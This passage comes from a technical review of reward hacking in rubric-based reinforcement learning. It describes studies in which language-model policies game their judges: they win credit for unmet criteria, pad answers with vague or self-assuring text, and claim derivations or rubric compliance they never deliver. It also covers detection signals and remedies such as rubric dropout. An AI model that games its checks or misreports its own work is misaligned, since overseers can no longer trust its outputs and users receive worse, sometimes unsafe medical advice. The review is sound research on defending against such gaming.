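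Models also get the direction of penalties wrong, in Dhole's example and elsewhere. A science rubric printed by Gunjal and colleagues assigns −1 to the criterion that an answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility. Read literally, this penalizes answers that avoid the mistake. The positive wording they used in training removes the ambiguity. Anyone using generated rubrics could also grade a known good answer first and check whether it triggers any penalties.

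When a language model writes the rubrics, the hardest problem to fix is the loss of independence. If the same model writes both the reference answer and the rubric, the two will agree even where both are wrong, and a judge with the same false belief won't catch the error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the models and data used to produce them. In their filtering step, the model that wrote the rubrics also checks them, and for the medical prompts, other models had decided which answer was better.

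Using a different model as the checker, as *ARES* does, helps only with mistakes that the two models don't share. Searching for bad answers that a rubric rewards can expose other gaps, but whoever runs the search still has to recognize a bad answer. A clinician would probably catch many of the most dangerous errors by checking only the criteria that name a drug, a dose or a time limit.

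## How does a policy game a prompt-specific rubric?

A policy can game a prompt-specific rubric in two ways. It can get credit for criteria its answers don't meet, because the judge makes mistakes. It can also meet more of the criteria while its answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. A stronger judge prevents much of the first problem but can't fix the second, because there the judge is already applying the rubric correctly.

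The most detailed evidence comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and the other a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI). The policy saw the prompts but not the rubrics, so it could only learn habits that earned credit on many of them.

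A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policy's answers at regular points in training. The panel counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed that it was. It used the same rubrics and scoring formula as the training judge, so any difference between their scores comes from their verdicts on individual criteria.

A gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's doesn't by itself prove gaming, since the training judge may just be more lenient. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant. A gap that grows during training is therefore the sign of gaming.

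### Credit for unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but didn't pass it 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

**exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria**

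Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the criterion worth 3, and two of them reject the one worth 5. A criterion counts as an error only if all three panel models reject it, so the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30%.

The table compares this rate with how often each judge wrongly passed a criterion when grading the untrained policy.

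| Training run | Criteria wrongly passed before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rates are much higher partly because the two columns have different denominators. The panel gave the untrained medical policy only about 25% of the available points, so a judge that wrongly passes 10% of all criteria is wrong about a large share of the ones it credits, even before training.

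The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak judge is harder to interpret, because the rate can go up when the policy earns more false credit or when it has fewer real improvements left to make. Either way, the later training did little good. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

HealthBench, which used neither the training judge nor the panel, gave a similar result. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and was still at 31.6% at step 450. The weak-judge policy therefore lost some of its improvement to gaming, but still scored higher than the untrained model.

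More capable policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave them higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

All these figures depend on the panel's verdicts, which can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the panel's members and both judges against about 3,200 verdicts from experts in each subject, on other rubrics and answers. They measured agreement with macro-F1, described earlier, on a scale of 0 to 100. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong judge scored just over 80 in both, about the same as the panel's members. Some of the credit that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may therefore have been deserved.

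A panel can also be too generous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on judge errors, describes policies whose answers fooled both the training judge and the stronger judge used to check it. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration with only one seed, so they can't say how much the results would change if they trained the same policy again.

### Three ways the judge goes wrong

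Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge marked a criterion as met and the whole panel disagreed. GPT-5.4 described each mistake in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented and involve a patient who feels dizzy after starting blood pressure tablets.

| Type of mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer says |
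|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises measuring blood pressure both sitting and standing | "Measure your blood pressure while sitting quietly." |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | Asks which other medicines the patient takes | "Some medicines can make dizziness worse." |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | States that dizziness often eases within a few weeks | "Dizziness is a common side effect of these tablets." |

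The first example answer leaves out half of what the criterion requires. The second implies that other medicines matter but doesn't include a question about them. The third is on the right topic but doesn't include the required claim. Every sentence in the last column is reasonable, so a judge can easily pass them.

Clearer instructions might not help much. The judges already had instructions to pass a compound criterion only if the answer met every part, except for lists of examples introduced by words like "such as". The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions in each category were nearly the same and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of general limits in how language models check criteria. That seems plausible, but GPT-5.4 both served on the panel that rejected the criteria and explained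 why the judge was wrong, so the categories partly reflect how one model describes disagreements.

A policy can learn to write vague sentences because they can get credit on many prompts. "Some medicines can make dizziness worse" would fit dozens of them. To ask the right question about a particular patient, the policy has to work out what information is missing. If the judge gives both the same credit, GRPO does not favor the harder one.

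*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the required content. GPT-5.5 took 1,000 answers that the judge had credited during training and deleted everything that met a particular criterion, leaving the general statements around it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini, a newer judge, did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdicts, but much less than it should have. Any required content that GPT-5.5 failed to delete would make the judges' error rates look higher than they were.

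In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion requires asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and never gives a schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations with the physicians' rubrics. With either judge, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. So a policy can game even a rubric written by experts if the judge applies it inaccurately. Each of these runs also used only one seed, though, and the result differs from Scale AI's medical run, where the score first rose by half.

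A policy can also exploit preferences that have nothing to do with the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer contained certain words, a certain format, a blessing or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to collect the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance, so training had little to reinforce.

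The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. This is worrying because a habit that often accompanies quality is hard to recognize as a trick. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the same training without the bonus and 42.8 for the untrained model. Because the researchers chose the size of the bonus, the experiment shows what a policy can learn to exploit, but not how strong such preferences are in ordinary judges.

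### A sign of when to stop training

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. Their measure, the self-internalization gap, compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in view:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt.
2. Calculate how probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is in view.
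3. Calculate how probable the same answers are under the same policy when it sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the first result from the second.

The probabilities are logarithms averaged over the tokens in each answer, so long answers don't automatically look less likely:

**gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric**

For example, if the average is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.5. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.1 and the average with it stays at −0.8, the gap narrows to −0.3. A gap near zero means that the policy, given only the prompt, tends to write the kind of answer it would write if it could read the rubric.

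In both weak-judge runs, the gap narrowed until about the middle of training and then leveled off or widened, while in both strong-judge runs it kept narrowing to the end. The gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and its best point came within 100 steps of the panel's best point in every run. The training judge's score didn't help locate the panel's best point, because it peaked at or just before the end of training even when the panel's score had been falling for some time.

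One possible flaw is that the gap could also narrow if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs, and the panel's scores for those answers stayed high. The check also showed that, even before training, the medical policy scored 0.75 when it could read the rubric, while training never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already write most of what the rubrics required, but it mainly had no way to know which points each rubric would contain.

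Longer answers don't explain the result either. Answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, which are the ones where the gap stopped narrowing.

Stopping at the right time had a modest benefit, at least in these runs. Across the three policy sizes in the weak-judge medical setting, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% in panel score, while choosing by the training judge's score lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because it only tracks whether the policy is moving toward answers that follow the rubric. In the strong-judge medical run, it gave no warning even though the answers were getting worse by another standard.

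### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final policy from that run with the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the final policy on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. The panel also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
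|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating also fell in the other three runs. It fell more with the weak judge, by about 2.3 points in medicine and 1.7 in science. With the strong judge, the science policy lost only 0.3 points.

The judges without a rubric still had instructions, which may have influenced the result. Their prompt listed five qualities to rate and instructed them to pay special attention to factual errors and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but the trained policy's answers fit the description of the longer, less accurate kind. No doctors compared the two sets of answers. However, all three models'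 scores moved in the same direction, and a fall of almost three points in conciseness is hard to attribute to the wording of a prompt.

The way the rubrics distribute weight is a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the 12,956 criteria for those 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while absence-based criteria, which included checks for false statements, carried only 8.6%. Almost half of the total weight was for stating a specific fact.

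This imbalance makes sense because a rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer about whiplash should contain, but can't list every false, irrelevant or misleading thing that someone might write about it.

During training, the policy improved on presence-based criteria, which held most of the points. The share of their weight that it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can satisfy many of these by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

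Answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training, gains on presence-based criteria correlated with increases in the number of factual claims (0.44) and incorrect claims (0.20), but barely with the proportion of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come more from making more claims than from a higher error rate per claim.

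All of this evidence is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria to see whether its answers stayed shorter and more accurate. They acknowledge this and suggest that experiment as a next step.

Their comparison on HealthBench doesn't supply the missing evidence. The trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on those questions, and they note that HealthBench's rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence-based criteria. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges never saw them, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less on HealthBench questions, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

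### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

In the bicarbonate example, points for correct arithmetic partly offset a dangerous dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, and prints part of a rubric that a policy could exploit in the same way. The rubric grades answers to a user who asks what could be causing their neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The weights below come from that rubric, but the two answers are invented.

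| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | met | not met |
| Avoids giving one certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
| States that the pain followed a car accident | 8 | not met | met |
| Describes whiplash or muscle strain as common | 7 | not met | met |
| **Score** | **34** | **19/34 = 0.56** | **24/34 = 0.71** |

Answer B wins even though it omits the symptoms that could mean internal bleeding. It earns 8 of its points by repeating what the user said in the question. The criterion for warning signs has the highest weight of the four, but two easier criteria together outweigh it.

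The full rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points, so the same swap would change the score by only about 0.02. That could still matter in training, because GRPO would reinforce B more strongly than A if they were otherwise equal.

In a weighted sum, the credit for meeting a criterion depends on its weight, not on how hard it is to meet. If a rubric gives equal weight to reminding someone to drink water and deciding whether they need an ambulance, a policy can raise its score faster by learning the reminder, because it takes no skill.

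To look for this in practice, the study trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with an ordinary weighted sum, using three seeds. It then scored the policy on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the prompt-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on consensus criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores, and it agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another.

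One test prompt was just "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One requires any emergency referral to be clear enough that it doesn't distract a worried parent from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation.

Stopping training early would not have prevented this policy's decline. When the researchers repeated the training with more checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

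They also measured the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recording how the training reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed the reward by only 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed the reward by 1.1, so the effects of the needless test and the deletion are too small to distinguish from noise.

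Compensation probably doesn't fully explain why deleting advice lowers the score so little. If the judge noticed that the advice was gone, the answer should lose the full weight of any criterion that required it. Fan and Yoon's deletion test suggests that the loss is also small because judges often keep giving credit for content that is no longer there. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

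### Missing criteria or the weighted sum?

The two studies disagree about why a policy can score higher while giving worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the scores are added up, and supports this by changing the calculation without rewriting the criteria.

In one version, related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them, and appropriateness ended at 34.9 instead of 26.0. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave a single rating, and appropriateness ended at 36.7. Two other changes barely changed the score. It ended at 27.1 with a limit on answer length, and at 25.3 with the weight of critical criteria tripled and that of trivial ones cut.

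These results are good evidence that the weighted sum does harm. But the untrained model scored 54.1, so changing the calculation recovered only about a third of the loss. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness nearly as much, to 34.2, which supports Scale AI's explanation. Both causes seem to be real, and most of the loss remains after fixing either one.

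The damage also depends on the subject. With a separate set of four criteria that suited every subject, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained writing policy to the original model.

In science, the same two judges disagreed. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the original model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but full of unnecessary material. DeepSeek judged the completeness worth the extra length and Luna did not, so whether this policy gamed its rubrics depends on how much padding a reader will accept.

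## Is a global rubric easier to game?

A short, vague global rubric is probably easier to game than a well-made set of prompt-specific rubrics, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Prompt-specific rubrics lose much of their advantage if they are very similar, because a policy can learn one habit that scores well on most of them.

A direct test would train two copies of a policy with the same prompts and judge, one on a global rubric and one on prompt-specific rubrics. A reference panel would grade both at regular intervals to show which policy the training judge overrates more. The five matched experiments described earlier mostly compare final test scores, and a low score can mean either that the policy gamed its rubric or that it learned little.

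Goel and colleagues come closest to an independent check. Claude Sonnet 4, which wasn't used to assign training rewards, gave similar scores to the policy trained only on general guidelines and the one trained only on goal-specific criteria. This is mild evidence against a large difference in gaming. However, their method penalizes plans longer than 750 words, which blocks one of the easiest ways to game either kind of rubric.

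The fixed-rubric run by Ma and colleagues is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. Three of the policy's four ratings were lower after training than before. For example, technical accuracy in finding weaknesses fell from 62.1 to 60.0, and the practical usefulness of the suggested fixes fell from 65.2 to 64.1. If the policy's score on the fixed rubric was rising at the same time, this would be gaming. But the drops are small, and the final ratings came from the same judge used in training.

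### How far an exploit spreads

The main argument against global rubrics is that a policy can exploit a flaw in a shared criterion on every prompt, so every training step can reinforce the exploit. *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies "well-organized" whatever the rest of the answer contains. A policy can exploit a flaw in a prompt-specific criterion only when that prompt comes up.

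Suppose a training set has 1,000 prompts and the policy could learn any of three tricks.

| Trick | Prompts where it pays | Gain on each | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in a global criterion | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exploiting a flaw in one prompt-specific rubric | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| A habit that suits most prompt-specific rubrics | 900 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The flaw in the global criterion is worth 1,000 times as much as the same flaw in a single prompt-specific rubric. The habit, which might be adding a list of extra facts, is worth 450 times as much as that single-rubric flaw, or a little under half as much as the global one.

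The policy also gets far more practice at exploiting the global flaw and the habit than at exploiting the isolated flaw. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt. At those settings, each of the 1,000 prompts would come up about 19 times. Training could reward exploiting the isolated flaw in only about 150 answers, compared with about 154,000 for the global flaw and 138,000 for the habit. If each of the 1,000 rubrics had its own flaw, the average gain from exploiting them all would again be 0.2, but the policy would have to learn 1,000 different tricks from about 150 answers each.

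The average gains understate how strongly GRPO would reinforce the habit, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If half the answers to a prompt use a trick and the answers are otherwise equal, those that use it score one standard deviation above the average, whether the trick adds 0.1 or 0.2 to the score. In that case, GRPO would reinforce the habit as strongly as the global flaw on the 900 prompts where the habit raises the score. Real answers also differ in other ways, so GRPO would still reinforce the trick with the larger gain somewhat more.

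*Rubric Dropout* also describes a possible real case of this. It trained Qwen3 models on the medical and science rubrics in RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit. On a separate science benchmark, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell 21.5 points from its peak.

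Each of these rubrics is specific to one prompt, but many contain stock criteria such as "uses clear language". The researchers blame these shared criteria for the collapse into templates. That's plausible, since headers and lists look organized on any topic. But the researchers didn't train a policy on the stock criteria alone, or on the rubrics without them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage the shared criteria caused.

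### What vague criteria leave to the judge

The second argument is that a judge relies more on its general impression when applying a broad criterion, such as "clear and complete", than when checking an answer for a specific dose. That impression might favor length, headings or a confident tone.

There is some evidence that judges have such preferences. Goel and colleagues saw research plans grow much longer in early experiments. They attribute this partly to judges' known preference for long answers and partly to the rubrics, since a longer plan is more likely to cover each criterion. Fan and Yoon describe judges giving undeserved credit to empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications. These judges seem to accept many kinds of text that sound responsible, whether confident like the assurances or cautious like the qualifications.

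But Fan and Yoon found this with prompt-specific criteria, so a precise requirement doesn't prevent it. Judges with no rubric are the least constrained, and they don't always choose the longer answer. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the trained medical policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model, but without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 93.6%. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, rubric-free judges also preferred the original model's much shorter medical answers.

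A capable judge's general impression can therefore protect against padding, but this doesn't make a vague rubric safe for training. The policies in those experiments had learned to score well with a different judge that was using a rubric. A policy trained directly against a judge's overall impression could learn whatever that judge happens to reward, and the judges that researchers can afford to run on every answer are usually weaker than those they use for the final check.

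### When nearly every answer passes

Broad criteria are also likely to saturate sooner, because most competent answers are clear and relevant. Exact ties give the policy no training signal, so it can't learn to game the rubric from them. Near-ties are more dangerous, because GRPO's rescaling magnifies small differences.

If 15 of 16 answers get full marks and the judge takes one point from the last because it has no headings, that answer ends up about 3.9 standard deviations below the average. This is true whether the point is worth a quarter of the score or a fiftieth. When only headings separate the answers, an arbitrary preference for them can therefore change the policy as much as a serious medical error would. The coarse rubrics that produced so many ties in Dhole's grading test would create many such groups if the judge's verdicts were slightly inconsistent.

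Prompt-specific rubrics can saturate too. In the main medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, the policy earned an average of 98.0% of the available reward over steps 400 to 600. Over those steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored its answers to HealthBench Hard at only 28.2%. The two figures come from different prompts and rubrics, so the gap between them doesn't measure gaming. But according to the training judge, the policy had almost nothing left to earn on its training rubrics, so small differences in the last 2% decided which answers GRPO reinforced. A global rubric would probably saturate earlier, but either kind can do so in a long enough run.

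### One habit across many rubrics

The best reply to the argument about spread is that prompt-specific rubrics aren't independent of each other. The same model often writes thousands of them from the same instructions, and the same judge applies them all. A trick that works on the judge can therefore raise scores on most prompts, even if no two rubrics share a criterion.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) gives an example of gaming with prompt-specific rubrics on science questions. One policy first learned to imitate answers from a stronger model that had seen each rubric and been told to score as high as possible. The policy was then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for mentioning the rubric or including assurances about their own correctness, structure or length.

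One question asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under an added constraint. The policy's answer claimed to contain the full derivation, to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric's criteria. The judge gave it full marks, while a different policy that wrote out actual formulas got 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, this time telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. That implies the habit was worth about 0.57 per flagged answer, far more than the 0.1 in the toy calculation. Some of the loss may have come from the new instruction making the judge stricter in general, and because only flagged answers were regraded, the two effects can't be separated. Even so, if a habit appears in three-quarters of the answers and accounts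 for roughly half the score, it is as bad as most flaws a global rubric could plausibly have.

But the rubrics alone didn't produce this habit. The second policy, which had learned from the stronger model's feedback on its own partial answers instead of imitating complete ones, made such claims in only 1.7% of its answers. In another run, where the stronger model wasn't told to maximize its score, the policy learned a different exploit, writing outlines that earned credit without the required content. The exploit a policy finds seems to depend partly on the habits it starts with.

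*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a milder example. In its editing test, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far from the 0.09 in the toy calculation's table. Naming only the general topic earned nothing, so the prompt-specific criteria did rule out completely generic filler. But a language model can easily name a relevant item, such as a particular disease or test.

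A policy trained on prompt-specific rubrics can also fool a judge that applies shared criteria. On nearly half of HealthBench's consensus criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the trained policy's answers when DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed them, up from about a quarter before training. In one answer, the advice to call emergency services first appeared after 2,165 characters. A lenient judge might accept that as a clear referral, while a stricter one would take into account that a frightened person may never read that far.

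### A shared rubric under pressure

A global rubric can include criteria for general faults, such as padding, false claims and needless complexity. Prompt-specific rubrics often leave these out. For example, in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, about 90% of the weight was on criteria for what a response should include.

The seven general guidelines used by Goel and colleagues, for example, require a research plan to be detailed and well justified, to have no overlooked flaws, and to be efficient in cost and effort.

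The researchers based the list on common failures of AI-written research ideas, such as vague proposals, and on rubric benchmarks such as HealthBench. In their main method, the judge first lists the plan's weaknesses. Then, for each of the ten goal-specific criteria, it records which guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates. A criterion counts as met only if there are no violations, so each guideline can affect a plan's score up to ten times.

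The training judge, a frozen copy of the 30-billion-parameter starting model, gave increasingly high scores on every guideline throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score stopped tracking the training judge's after about step 120, and the two judges' scores on the guideline about detail diverged after about step 140. Later plans contained more superfluous details, which Goel and colleagues suspect were fooling the training judge. A word limit prevented the policy from gaining by making its plans ever longer, but it could still fill them with unnecessary detail.

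The guideline on cost and effort failed more clearly. The training judge rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while Claude rated them as less and less efficient. Human experts already found a problem in plans from step 100, before the two judges' overall scores diverged. They preferred the trained model's plans overall, but found them more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 43.7%. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that training made the plans more complicated, and attribute this to the judge's poor ability to assess efficiency.

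The criterion against needless work failed to prevent it because the judge couldn't apply the criterion well. Besides following the guidelines, each plan also had to satisfy ten specific criteria, and adding a component for each one can easily make a plan expensive. The experiment shows that a policy can satisfy a judge on a shared criterion while getting worse at what the criterion describes, but it doesn't show that the shared criteria caused more gaming than the specific ones.

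### Is a short list easier to check?

Goel and colleagues could spot the problem with the efficiency guideline because the same seven guidelines applied to every plan. They could track the two judges' scores on each guideline through training and see where the scores diverged. A criterion that belongs to one prompt may be graded only a few times in a whole run, which is too few to show a trend. This advantage of shared criteria partly makes up for the damage that a flaw in one can do.

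Developers can also test a shared text against human preferences before they use it. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed guide that a judge follows when it writes new criteria for each pair of answers. The guide sets out general principles and the failures the judge must never excuse. To improve the guide, one model proposes adding, deleting or changing principles, and another uses each revised guide to judge about 2,000 pairs of answers that people have already compared. The guides that produce the judgments closest to the human choices go on to the next round.

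The same procedure would be impractical for 20,000 separate rubrics, because each would need its own set of human comparisons. It is also a limited defense against gaming, because the 2,000 pairs are existing answers and a policy in training will produce new ones to suit the judge. A guide could agree with people on every pair and still have a flaw that none of those answers exploited.

Once someone finds a flaw, a shared rule is a quick way to fix it because the rule applies to every prompt without anyone rewriting a rubric. The judge's instructions in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) include several such rules. Length, the number of headings and confident wording earn no credit by themselves, a short answer that meets a criterion well is not marked down for being short, and a false central claim should normally keep the correctness score low, however polished the answer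 is. The added instruction in *OPD Before RL* worked the same way, and it removed about half of one policy's score. However, the researchers used it only to regrade finished answers. A policy trained under that instruction from the start might have written real derivations or found another trick, such as the outlines.

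## What makes rubric rewards harder to game?

No published remedy completely stops a policy from gaming its rubric, but several reduce the damage. The one with the best evidence gives credit only when an answer meets every criterion in a related group. In one medical experiment, it recovered a little over a third of the quality lost to ordinary rubric training. Methods that revise the rubric during training also raise final scores, but their tests don't directly show whether gaming fell.

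A stronger training judge also helps, as the Scale AI runs showed, but it makes every answer more expensive to grade. Most of the remedies below keep the same judge and change the rubric or how the judge's verdicts become a score.

### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can perfect a trick if the same criterion rewards it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* therefore removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at each training step and scores the answers on the rest:

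**score at this step = weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ weight of all kept criteria**

The judge grades all answers to a prompt with the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. The selection of criteria changes each time the prompt comes up, but at least three always remain. The method adds no judge calls, and a team whose judge checks one criterion per call could save money by skipping the dropped criteria.

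Rubric dropout is borrowed from neural networks, where switching off random units during training stops the network from relying on any one of them. In a rubric, dropout shrinks every criterion's expected contribution to the reward by the same proportion, before GRPO's rescaling. It therefore changes the noise in the reward but doesn't make a trick less rewarding, on average, compared with meeting the other criteria.

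Suppose dropout gives each criterion a 50% chance of being left out, and two answers both lead their group's average by 6 points. The first answer's lead comes from a single criterion, while the second leads by one point on each of six. Both leads shrink to 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 points for the first answer and about 1.2 for the second. Noise slows learning, so dropout should slow a trick that exploits one criterion more than it slows a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

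If the intuition is right, dropout should do little against a habit that raises scores on many criteria at once, such as listing extra facts, because that looks like broad improvement. It may also do little to stop gaming of stock criteria like "well-organized", because each prompt gets its own random selection and such a criterion would still count on about half the prompts at every step.

The researchers repeated the earlier medical and science runs with dropout at three model sizes. The training judge and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policies on separate benchmarks. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. The gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's.

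| Policy | Dropout | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: gap | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | none | 28.2 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 37.2 |
| 8B | 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 56.8 | 29.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 57.4 | 29.5 |
| 4B | none | 23.2 | 46.9 | 41.6 | 46.6 |
| 4B | 30% | 23.9 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 40.1 |
| 4B | 50% | 26.2 | 44.4 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B | none | 16.3 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
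| 1.7B | 30% | 18.0 | 50.7 | 36.8 | 45.2 |
| 1.7B | 50% | 16.3 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 43.9 |

Dropout narrowed the gap everywhere except for the smallest medical policy. The science gains are fairly convincing, but the medical ones may be noise. The largest medical gain was 3.0 points, for the 4B policy with 50% dropout. When the researchers trained that policy again, it averaged 23.1, no better than the run without dropout. Almost every other result comes from a single run.

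Dropout also reduces the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The peaks were similar, so stopping training at the peak would work at least as well. In medicine, the 8B run without dropout peaked at 31.2, above the 30.1 that dropout averaged late in training. But finding the peak requires regular checks with a stronger judge or a warning sign such as the self-internalization gap.

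Dropout is less effective when two criteria are near-duplicates, because dropping each with a probability of 50% removes both only a quarter of the time. A second version groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a whole, which takes one extra pass over the rubrics before training. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of the two 4B medical runs with ordinary dropout. It scored 0.3 points lower than the better run.

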